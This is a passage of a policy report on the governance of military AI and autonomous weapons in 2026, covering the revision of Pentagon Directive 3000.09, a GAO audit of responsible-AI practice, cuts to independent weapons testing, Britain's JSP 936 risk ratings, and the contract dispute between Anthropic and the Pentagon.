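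The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls the memorandum's standard precise. The definitions are clear, but they don't specify how often a system must succeed or how far outside its intended conditions it must work. The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard test methods for White House review, and those methods may answer both questions. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum keeps its predecessor's language on human accountability and civil liberties but drops the earlier requirement for several layers of review before deployment.

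The deadline for the new directive was September 3, 2026. No revised version was public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to rely on. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without announcing it, as the Joint Staff did with its targeting doctrine in April. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, and to explain it, but not to tell the public.

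Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganising how it buys and uses autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo with plans for a new drone command to begin operating by October 2027. The reported milestones include talks with Congress about the command's buying powers by the end of December and a nomination for its commander by January 7, but not a new Directive 3000.09.

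### How fast approval should be

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the revision a week after Trump ordered it. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego's office (2026) warned that weaker safeguards and rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks.

Gallego also made the less familiar argument that autonomous weapons could endanger American access to bases abroad. American forces depend on allies for permission to station troops in their countries and fly over them. If an autonomous weapon killed civilians in one of those countries, its government might withdraw permission. An enemy would then have a reason to trick the weapon into attacking the wrong people. Opaque models increase this danger because neither their designers nor their users can list all the inputs that would fool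 the models.

The letter asked Hegseth to answer six questions by June 26, including whether the Pentagon had studied this possibility and which staff were responsible for limiting civilian harm. Two of the questions covered decision support as well as weapons, although the directive mostly does not cover decision support.

Supporters of faster approval reply that delay is dangerous too. The White House blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the military while rivals deployed AI and autonomous weapons. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, states that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Soldiers under drone attack can die waiting for a defence still under review. Autonomous weapons could also keep working where an enemy has jammed the radio links that remotely operated weapons need.

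The government argued in another 2018 paper that automated targeting can hit military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If that is true of a particular weapon, slow approval may lead to more civilian deaths. But finding out whether the weapon is that accurate and safe requires testing, which a faster schedule may reduce. The case for faster approval is therefore strongest where delays come from paperwork, waiting for signatures or repeating another office's review.

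Outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay the senior review causes, because officials have disclosed little about which weapons have gone through it (DefenseScoop, 2024). Congress now gets a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, under a requirement that runs until the end of 2029.

The counter-drone memo that Hegseth signed in September 2026 could rush a different step, the legal review. It set a ten-day target for these reviews, which Directive 3000.09 requires without a time limit. Ten days may be enough to review a new version of a familiar gun. But if a weapon relies on an opaque classifier, the lawyer reviewing it needs to know how often, and in what conditions, it mistakes civilian aircraft for enemy drones, and testers may not have that answer in time.

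Many counter-drone weapons also qualify for the exemptions from senior review, because they defend bases and ships against equipment and an operator supervises them. For those weapons, the legal review is one of the few points at which someone outside the programme can object. A lawyer with ten days and incomplete data may find it easier to agree than to sign the explanation the memo requires for a refusal.

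### What Congress may write into law

The Pentagon can change Directive 3000.09 itself, but it could not change the directive's review process if Congress made that process law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the 2027 defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would turn the review process into law while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. It would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that systems work in realistic conditions. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

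The draft also specifies that human judgment requires people to be able to supervise a system, intervene and end its attack, take manual control if it fails, and see adequate data on what it is doing. It would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would ban lethal force by autonomous systems "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". That would give the directive's phrase the force of law, though people would still disagree about what levels are appropriate.

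For accident investigators, the most useful addition is a requirement to keep records of target selection data and logic. It resembles a clause in the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a bill by Senator Mark Kelly that the committee adopted in part. The official text on GovInfo would require records of "relevant target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" that are good enough for a review after an attack. Kelly's bill would also give operators enough information about a weapon's decision logic to understand and oversee it.

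The word "logic" has no obvious meaning for a neural network. Suppose the tank drone attacks a tractor. The record might contain the image, the version of the model, its score of 0.91 for "tank", the threshold of 0.85 for an attack, and the operator's commands. Investigators could see that the model had misclassified the tractor and could ask who had chosen the threshold, but they still wouldn't know why the tractor scored 0.91. Most opaque models could comply if officials accept such a record as the weapon's logic, but hardly any could if officials require the reasons behind the score.

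The Senate draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Mechanics can judge an opaque model that predicts pump failures by counting its right and wrong alerts, but wrongful attacks are rarer and harder to detect than faulty pumps. Recording near misses would give the Pentagon more cases to learn from before a failure killed someone.

Much of the draft follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Their bill is looser than the directive in some respects. The under secretary for research and engineering would carry out both reviews, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs only before fielding, so fewer officials could stop a weapon. But approvals would expire after three years. The defense secretary could exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if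 he found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, provided no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days.

Basumallik and colleagues find no mention of the urgent-need waiver in the Senate draft, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. They suggest that Congress could set the rules to expire after one or two years, so that it has to correct any that prove too rigid.

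The House bill has less detail on weapons but addresses the gap around decision support. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House committee also wants guidelines, which would cover Maven, for software that plans operations, develops targets, matches weapons to them or recommends attacks.

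Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change". He said that human planners with different expertise check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its decision. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, agreed that AI in targeting needs congressional oversight, but worried that lawmakers would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the software improved.

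None of this was law by early December 2026. The two chambers still had to agree on a final text, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes total defence spending as the hardest point of disagreement. Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the policy bill and the spending bill together, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. The autonomy rules could therefore fail because of an unrelated dispute over money. If that happens, the Democrats who wrote most of the Senate version could revive the rules in the next Congress, when their party will have the majority.

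## What the 2026 audit found about the Pentagon's responsible AI rules

Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons, but much of the Pentagon's AI sorts images, plans operations or defends networks. The teams that build the Pentagon's AI work under five ethical principles from 2020 and six tenets from 2021 for putting those principles into practice. On October 14, 2026, GAO published *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit that includes a survey of ten projects.

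### The five principles and six tenets

The defense secretary adopted the principles in a February 2020 memo. In plain words, they are:

- Responsible: people use judgment and care, and remain answerable for the AI they build and use.
- Equitable: the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to limit unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and auditors can examine its methods, data sources and documentation.
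- Reliable: each system has defined uses, and testers check it for those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

An opaque model can satisfy the record-keeping part of the "traceable" principle. It is less clear whether people who cannot explain a model have an appropriate understanding of it, but the principle does not mention reasons for individual outputs.

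The deputy defense secretary set out the six tenets in May 2021. The governance tenet calls for offices that oversee AI and are accountable for it. "Warfighter trust" covers training, testing and real-time monitoring, and "requirements validation" means including responsible AI in a system's requirements. The other three cover managing risk throughout a system's life, cooperating with allies and industry, and training a workforce. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks, which the Pentagon calls lines of effort, and assigned them to particular offices.

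A team could follow this guidance with a neural network that nobody can explain. If the team were training the network to spot camouflaged vehicles, it would write down that purpose, set requirements that testers can check, and keep records of the data and design. It would also report the test results, plan how to monitor the network in the field, and make sure that someone could turn it off.

Neither document is a Pentagon instruction. An instruction assigns duties to named offices and stays in force until someone cancels or replaces it, so an inspector can find an office in breach. The 2021 memo mostly sets priorities, and a project manager who neglects one has not clearly broken a rule. The principles bind more firmly in weapons programmes because Directive 3000.09 repeats them.

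A later memo can also change what an earlier one means in practice. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, itself a memo, directed the Pentagon's AI office to bring existing AI guidance into line with it, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). As GAO describes it, the strategy also expands the meaning of responsible AI to include using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. This addition concerns what a supplier may forbid, whereas the 2021 tenets mostly concern how carefully the Pentagon builds and tests AI.

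### What the ten projects reported

GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon between June 12 and August 14, 2025, and asked each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition, AI agents and a tool for seeing through camouflage.

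| Subject | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Applying the governance tenet | All had taken at least one step |
| Bodies to oversee AI | Nine had established them in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Requirements that match the tenets | Four projects had none |
| Continuous monitoring after fielding | Seven expected it, three did not know |
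| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |

Setting up an oversight body was evidently easier than changing what a system had to do. The four projects without matching requirements are the most worrying result. If a target recogniser is only required to find 90% of vehicles, a tester has no clear grounds to fail it for lacking training records.

The three officials who did not know about monitoring had not ruled it out. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage. But a team has to plan for monitoring early, because counting the recogniser's errors in the field requires someone to save its outputs and later find out what was really there. That work may require storage, network access and an analyst's time.

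The tenets encourage teams to look for risks, so six teams identifying them is not necessarily a bad sign. The other four may have had safe projects or may not have looked hard enough.

Some respondents described obstacles that even a careful team could not remove alone. According to Bot Mutiny, the Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A team cannot make a model traceable if the supplier has not provided the necessary records. The Marine Corps reported that responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment.

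The survey is evidence that these gaps exist, but GAO warns that it cannot show how common they are. The Pentagon knew of 378 AI uses in February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. Finding four of ten projects without matching requirements would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 12% to 74% if GAO had chosen the ten at random. It did not, so even that range is unreliable. The officials surveyed were also describing their own projects, and they answered before Hegseth's strategy made speed a higher priority.

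### Three people in a ten-person office

Six of the ten respondents said that sharing tools and good practice would make it easier to follow the tenets. Such sharing is partly the job of the Responsible AI Division in the Pentagon's AI office. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts there, including one for an AI ethicist, but by February 2026 the division had filled only three.

The military services and agencies do most of the practical work, so the division does not have to examine every project. If it tried, each of its three members would cover 126 of the 378 known uses. With all ten posts filled, each would cover about 38.

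A council that brings the division together with the services also stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025. AI office officials said other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told GAO they had problems during those months that collaboration could have eased, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). By April 2026, the Pentagon had yet to complete 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan.

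GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter with defined duties and a meeting schedule, and that it address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. It had done neither by October 22, but the audit had come out only eight days earlier. The staffing promise is harder to believe because AI office officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. Their office had reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the Pentagon moved it under the under secretary for research and engineering.

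The Pentagon has not always acted on recommendations it agreed with. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering it to carry out older recommendations, including one to set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to that workforce.

### Why opaque models need more testing

When nobody can explain a model, showing that it is safe depends more on test results. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that people can exercise proper judgment over a military AI system only if they understand its operating boundaries, which takes rigorous testing and training.

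The amount of testing can be large. Suppose a target recogniser makes a dangerous error with probability *p* in each independent trial. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score, testers can set that chance at 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

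After 300 trials without an error, testers can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. To be as confident that it is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 trials without an error.

Those figures apply only to conditions like the ones in the trials. If snow, smoke or a new kind of decoy could each change the result, testers have to try each one and the combinations. An interpretable model can spare them some of this work. If they can see that it uses only a vehicle's heat and speed, they don't have to test different paints, as they would with an opaque model. Testers also have to repeat many of the trials after each retraining.

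### Cuts to the independent test office

The services run many of their own trials, but an independent office checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The office reports to both the defense secretary and Congress.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30. The number had risen to 45 by January 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on June 30, found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff said they had to cover more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that one of the units the reorganisation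 eliminated had handled emerging technologies.

Oversight is thinnest on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track that lets the services skip some of the usual purchasing steps and is meant to finish programmes within five years. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programmes (about 14%). The services have their own testers, so the other 95 or so may still have been tested, and many of the 110 may contain no AI. But staff at the office worried that the services could choose the fast track to avoid tests that the law requires for other programmes.

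The office's total list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of those removed had finished testing, and the services had cancelled or merged others. GAO identified no case in which a faulty weapon reached troops because of the cuts, but this is only slightly reassuring because the office now has fewer people to find such cases.

The 2025 reorganisation also cut the office's budget by almost 80%, according to an August 2026 letter to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. The Arms Control Association reports that the administration has nonetheless proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The committee members also complained that the office's unclassified annual reports had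 disappeared from its website by the end of July. Such reports may be the only evidence outsiders can read about how an opaque weapon performs.

### Hegseth's case for speed

Hegseth gave practical reasons for shrinking the test office. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes his memo, in which he said the office had redundant functions that slowed weapons delivery. He expected to save $300 million a year. GAO found that the changes did streamline some processes.

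He made the broader argument in a November 2025 speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance of buying something that disappoints, and operational risk is the danger to troops who fight without what they need. In a January 2026 speech, he complained of staffing and committee cycles that took months or years. He made the same argument as in his AI strategy, that delay is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully behave as its makers intend.

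A base under drone attack may be better off with a defence that works 80% of the time this year than with one that works 95% of the time in three years. But the service can only make that judgement if it knows how reliable the first system is. If it fields the system without finding out, acquisition risk becomes operational risk, because troops will discover the faults in combat. This is more likely with an opaque model, since engineers cannot find its faults by reading it.

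The argument for cutting safeguards also depends on their being a major cause of delay, but the available evidence points mostly to other causes, and immature technology is a large one. SimIS's *GAO* (2026), a contractor's summary of GAO's annual review of weapons, reports that 18 of 40 programmes entered the rapid prototyping route with immature technology between 2018 and 2025. The average time to deliver a capability has risen to more than 12 years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) argues that requiring mature technology at the start could speed up delivery.

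Missing or slow administration caused other delays. The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) reported in November 2024 that the AI office was overdue with its AI policy and a plan for adopting AI, which left officials confused about who was responsible for what. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that GAO's review of federal AI purchases also linked delays to traditional buying timetables and a lack of experts. Hegseth's complaint about committees hardly fits the responsible AI council, because it did not meet for months and some teams had more trouble without it.

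Testing does cause some delay, especially when testers arrive late and find faults that are expensive to fix. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for updating test policy, and urged the Pentagon to involve testers earlier and test in quick, repeated rounds. GAO says the Pentagon accepted seven in full and five in part, and rejected one. According to the lawmakers' letter, the Pentagon had acted on none of them by August 2026.

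None of these sources measures how many days responsible AI checks add to a project, so Hegseth could still be right about particular programmes. Records of missed deadlines under his counter-drone memo could help settle the question by showing whether lawyers and testers delay a weapon for longer than budget and purchasing offices do.

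## British and NATO rules that raise scrutiny with risk

In Britain, the more harm a military AI system could do, the more senior the person who must approve it. This rule comes from the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). A Joint Service Publication (JSP) sets policy for the ministry and all the armed forces. JSP 936 uses "must" for duties and "should" for good practice, so staff can tell which parts are binding more easily than they can with the Pentagon's 2021 memo on responsible AI.

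### Whom JSP 936 binds

JSP 936 applies to everyone in the ministry who researches, buys, tests or uses AI, from the first idea for a system until its disposal. It applies to suppliers through the staff who hire them, who must require a company to show that it can build a product as dependable as its use demands.

Support work falls under the same rules as combat. The rules cover systems such as software that recognises objects in surveillance images, language models for human resources, and tools for planning logistics. Public search engines and predictive text on phones are exempt, and so are common office tools such as Microsoft Copilot if the risk from their output is low.

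Each main part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that someone is accountable for each project and that serious problems reach the right level. These officers do not test or certify systems themselves.

### How a project gets its rating

Every project starts with an assessment of the harm its AI could do, and staff must repeat it after any change that could alter the risk. They weigh the likelihood and impact of the harm together and choose one of five ratings.

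| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The part of the ministry running the project, which can delegate the decision |
| Major | A body that covers all of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Severe or critical | The ministry's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, ministers |

A cheap program may therefore need a minister's approval. AI that helps to deliver force gets special attention, as does AI whose use is new or contentious. If a system poses an unacceptable risk, staff must stop using it until they can manage that risk.

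The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. This encourages teams to build good safeguards, but the rating understates the risk if they work less well than assumed. Suppose a program wrongly marks 2 in every 100 civilian vehicles as military. If human reviewers catch 95% of these errors, as the team assumes, 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 ends up on the target list. If they catch only half, 1 in 100 does. The lower catch rate is plausible, given how many of the AI's errors people missed in the law school experiment.

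### What "understanding" requires

The ministry has five ethical principles for AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Under "understanding", the relevant people must appropriately understand a system and its outputs, and designers must build in ways for them to do so.

JSP 936 accepts that designers may know how they trained a network and still be unable to explain one of its decisions in terms a person could follow. The ministry responds that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems", which testing can establish.

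Staff must identify each group that deals with the system and what that group needs to understand. Designers should then give each group suitable explanations and a measure of the model's uncertainty. When software advises an operator, staff should identify other sources of the same information and where those sources came from. The reviewers of the Minab target could have used such a source, provided it did not draw on the same old database. The steps on explanations, uncertainty and other sources are recommendations, so a team can depart from them without breaking a rule. If security or a supplier's trade secrets prevent full visibility, staff should find another way to understand the system well enough.

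An opaque model can meet this standard, but its opacity counts against it. For any component rated major or above, staff should record why they chose AI over existing technology and get agreement for the choice. The ministry must not adopt a model that is too complex or unpredictable to assure to the level its use requires.

### A route planner and a target recogniser

Two examples show how much the procedure varies. One program plans routes for supply lorries between bases in Britain. The other picks out armoured vehicles in drone video and recommends them as targets. JSP 936 sets no numerical thresholds, so the ratings here are illustrative.

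| Step | Route planner | Target recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Drivers, other road users, units awaiting supplies | Operators, friendly troops, people targeted, nearby civilians |
| Likely harm from an error | Late deliveries, occasionally an unsuitable road | An attack on the wrong people |
| Rating | Minor | Severe |
| Approval | Local managers, if the Army delegates it | The second most senior civil servant, or ministers |
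| What users need to understand | Which roads and loads it handles badly | When it fails, how uncertain it is, and what else to check |
| Evidence before use | Routes at least as safe as those human planners choose | Trials with decoys, bad weather and unfamiliar vehicles |
| Checks during use | Periodic comparison with human plans | Close monitoring, and an expert's check of important outputs |

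If the Army later used the same planner for fuel convoys near a front line, an unexplained wrong turn could get drivers killed. The planner would then need a new assessment and probably a higher rating, even though it would still be logistics software. The recogniser might be rated minor if analysts used it only to sort old training footage.

Teams can also lower the risk by restricting the AI, for instance to a certain area, period or function. Britain's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), recommends that early machine-learning models in aircraft stay fixed after training and work only in defined conditions. It adds that the design of the wider system can make the AI less critical. For example, an ordinary program could block any AI command that would push an engine past its limits, and engineers would not need to know why the AI gave it.

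### NATO's principle and the EU's exclusion

NATO's 2021 AI strategy contains six principles of responsible use. One, "explainability and traceability", commits members to AI that is appropriately understandable and transparent, with checks at national or NATO level. The 2024 revision kept the principles and put more emphasis on shared testing.

NATO has no inspectorate that examines members' AI, and governments check their own systems. The alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was still developing a certification standard when the ministry published JSP 936. A member that ignores the principle faces no formal penalty and could block any attempt to create one, because NATO decides by consensus.

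Pressure can still come from allies. Before British forces use AI developed abroad, a senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy, so Britain may refuse software from a country that keeps poor records. Britain seems less likely to refuse American software. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (War on the Rocks, 2026) describes Britain as reliant on US technology, and in September 2026 its new prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a further AI partnership with the United States.

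Most NATO members also belong to the European Union, whose AI Act will require developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Article 2(3) exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The exclusion depends on what a system is used for, regardless of who built it. If an army buys a civilian image classifier and adapts it to find tanks, the Act does not cover the army's version, but the developer must still comply with the Act for the civilian version. The Act also covers products sold for both civilian and military use, and military systems that a police force later adopts for ordinary policing.

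The documents that came with the civilian classifier may help an army, but they describe how it behaves in civilian conditions. JSP 936, which applies in Britain whatever the EU does, partly fills this gap. When the ministry buys a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle that contains AI, staff must identify how military conditions differ from those it was designed for and test whether it performs worse in them. They should pay particular attention to what an enemy might do to it.

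### How the British rules work in practice

Most of the public evidence comes from the UK Ministry of Defence itself. Its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises statements from the 17 organisations that had appointed senior officers for responsible AI, and describes the work as "at a formative stage". Over half the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The biggest problem in all the statements was a shortage of qualified staff. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms, and the policy had not yet been fully translated into guidance for particular uses.

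*Laying the Groundwork* does not give the number of projects in each risk class, or how many projects approvers refused or sent back. Without those figures, nobody outside the ministry can tell whether senior approval stops any projects. Even a list of projects is hard to find. Drone Wars UK, the campaign group that published *Killing By Code*, believes it was the first to publish one.

Part 2 of JSP 936 contains the detailed method for rating a project but was not public in mid-2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for teams that build AI for the ministry. A companion page, *The UK's AI Principles*, describes a library of earlier projects where teams can look up the ethical concerns raised and the safeguards chosen. These examples could make ratings more consistent, but outsiders may not be able to read them.

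Guidance was still incomplete in 2026. The law firm Burges Salmon found that the legal and ethical part of the ministry's new handbook for AI practitioners was still in development. In a review of JSP 936 included in a PulseAugur digest, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow found practical difficulties in applying its requirements. The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due in November 2026. In April, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, still listed the 2024 version, and no later one appears to be public.

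Meanwhile, ministers want AI in service sooner. In June 2026 the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* announced a unit with exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls". The announcement promises responsible use but does not specify whether the unit can skip the approvals in JSP 936. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record an earlier discussion of how the process for urgent purchases might need to change for AI.

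### Whether grading by risk improves on confinement

Confinement would sort systems by function, whereas the British ratings depend on what could go wrong in a particular use. Grading by risk is the better design in principle, because it would subject the convoy planner to scrutiny, which confinement would not, and would allow the harmless use of a target recogniser that confinement would forbid.

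The weakness of tying scrutiny to risk is that someone has to judge the risk, and those closest to a project have a reason to judge it low, because a "moderate" rating keeps the decision inside the organisation that wants the system, while a "major" one sends it to outsiders. An auditor can easily see whether a headquarters is using an opaque model to choose targets, but would need to know a lot about the model and its safeguards to show that "moderate" should have been "major".

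Grading scrutiny by risk also rules out very little in advance. The ministry publishes no list of forbidden systems and thinks most proposed uses of AI could become acceptable with the right design and controls. Anyone who believes that no safeguard could make an opaque targeting model acceptable will therefore prefer confinement.

Neither approach easily handles cases where a low-risk system's outputs inform riskier decisions elsewhere. If a planning system with a minor risk rating forecasts that one brigade will have fuel and another will not, commanders may choose their attack based on that forecast. JSP 936 requires senior officers to have ways of capturing risks that arise from other AI projects, but someone must first notice that the projects are connected.

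I think grading is the better approach if someone independent checks the ratings. The ministry could have an outside team re-rate a random sample of minor and moderate projects each year and publish how often it disagreed. That would cost little and show whether organisations were rating their own projects too low.

### The 2026 debate on letting AI select targets

Britain does not currently use lethal weapons that act without human involvement, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* reports that the Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems in February 2026 because it considered the rules out of date.

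The debate became public at the end of May, when Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that it must be possible to take the human out of the process when necessary, because Britain's adversaries will not accept the same limits. The Greek business paper Oikonomikos Tachydromos (2026) reports that Carns saw no conflict with existing policy. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, and that other NATO countries are having similar debates.

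Carns may be right about the policy. Like the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", the British wording could cover a drone that picks its own targets within limits a commander has set. Britain could therefore start letting AI select targets without rewording its policy, although under JSP 936 such a weapon would probably need approval at the top of the ministry.

The military argument for autonomy is strongest where jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, as often happens in Ukraine. But jamming may also cause mistakes. In May, Ukrainian drones accidentally hit an oil facility in Latvia, possibly because Russian interference disrupted their autonomous systems. In July, a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, according to War on the Rocks. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, warned that removing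 people from targeting decisions would strain the legal rules on accountability, predictability and the protection of civilians.

Decision support may reduce the human role sooner than autonomous weapons do. Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web to connect its sensors, commanders and weapons, with the first parts due in 2026. In one of POST's hypothetical examples, a radar detects a suspected tank, a drone confirms it, and the system picks the best weapon nearby. In January the ministry named 26 companies to develop AI for Asgard, a related Army programme. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) reports that critics warn faster targeting will kill more civilians. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* quotes a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. That is one every 29 seconds, and rating the software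 before the war would not give anyone more time to look at each target.

War on the Rocks calls for mandatory testing and for openness about how Britain introduces military AI. New international limits look unlikely for now. Two EU diplomats said Britain was among the states that resisted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons at talks in Geneva in November (Banner and Backbone, *This Week in Palantalk*, 2026).

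## The contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Even if a government drops its own limits on AI in targeting, the companies that supply the models may insist on theirs. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes, and the Pentagon excluded the company's products from its systems. Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's actions. Much of the argument concerned what a supplier might train into a model whose workings its customer cannot interpret.

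### From "any lawful use" to exclusion

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest chronology. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and that July it made agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic's usage policy let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while those limits were in force.

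In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses" on a new platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier. In his AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon bar a company's products. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

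The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic under two laws, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove the company's products. Claude was reportedly part of Maven at the time, during the war with Iran.

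### Who should decide what a model may do

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic control. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace a company's chief executive.

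Commanders also need to know before an operation whether their software will work as needed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier staying in a critical military system while reserving control over lawful uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Such a call would be useless during a missile attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei maintained that the company had never objected to a particular operation.

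Anthropic's best argument is about reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that, based on its training and testing, Claude was not safe for either use. He wrote that the company set the limits because it knew how its models fail, not because it doubted the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. A company that makes bolts can decline to sell them for aircraft if it doubts they will hold. When a model is opaque, the developer's testing may be the best evidence available, so the developer's warnings deserve weight. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

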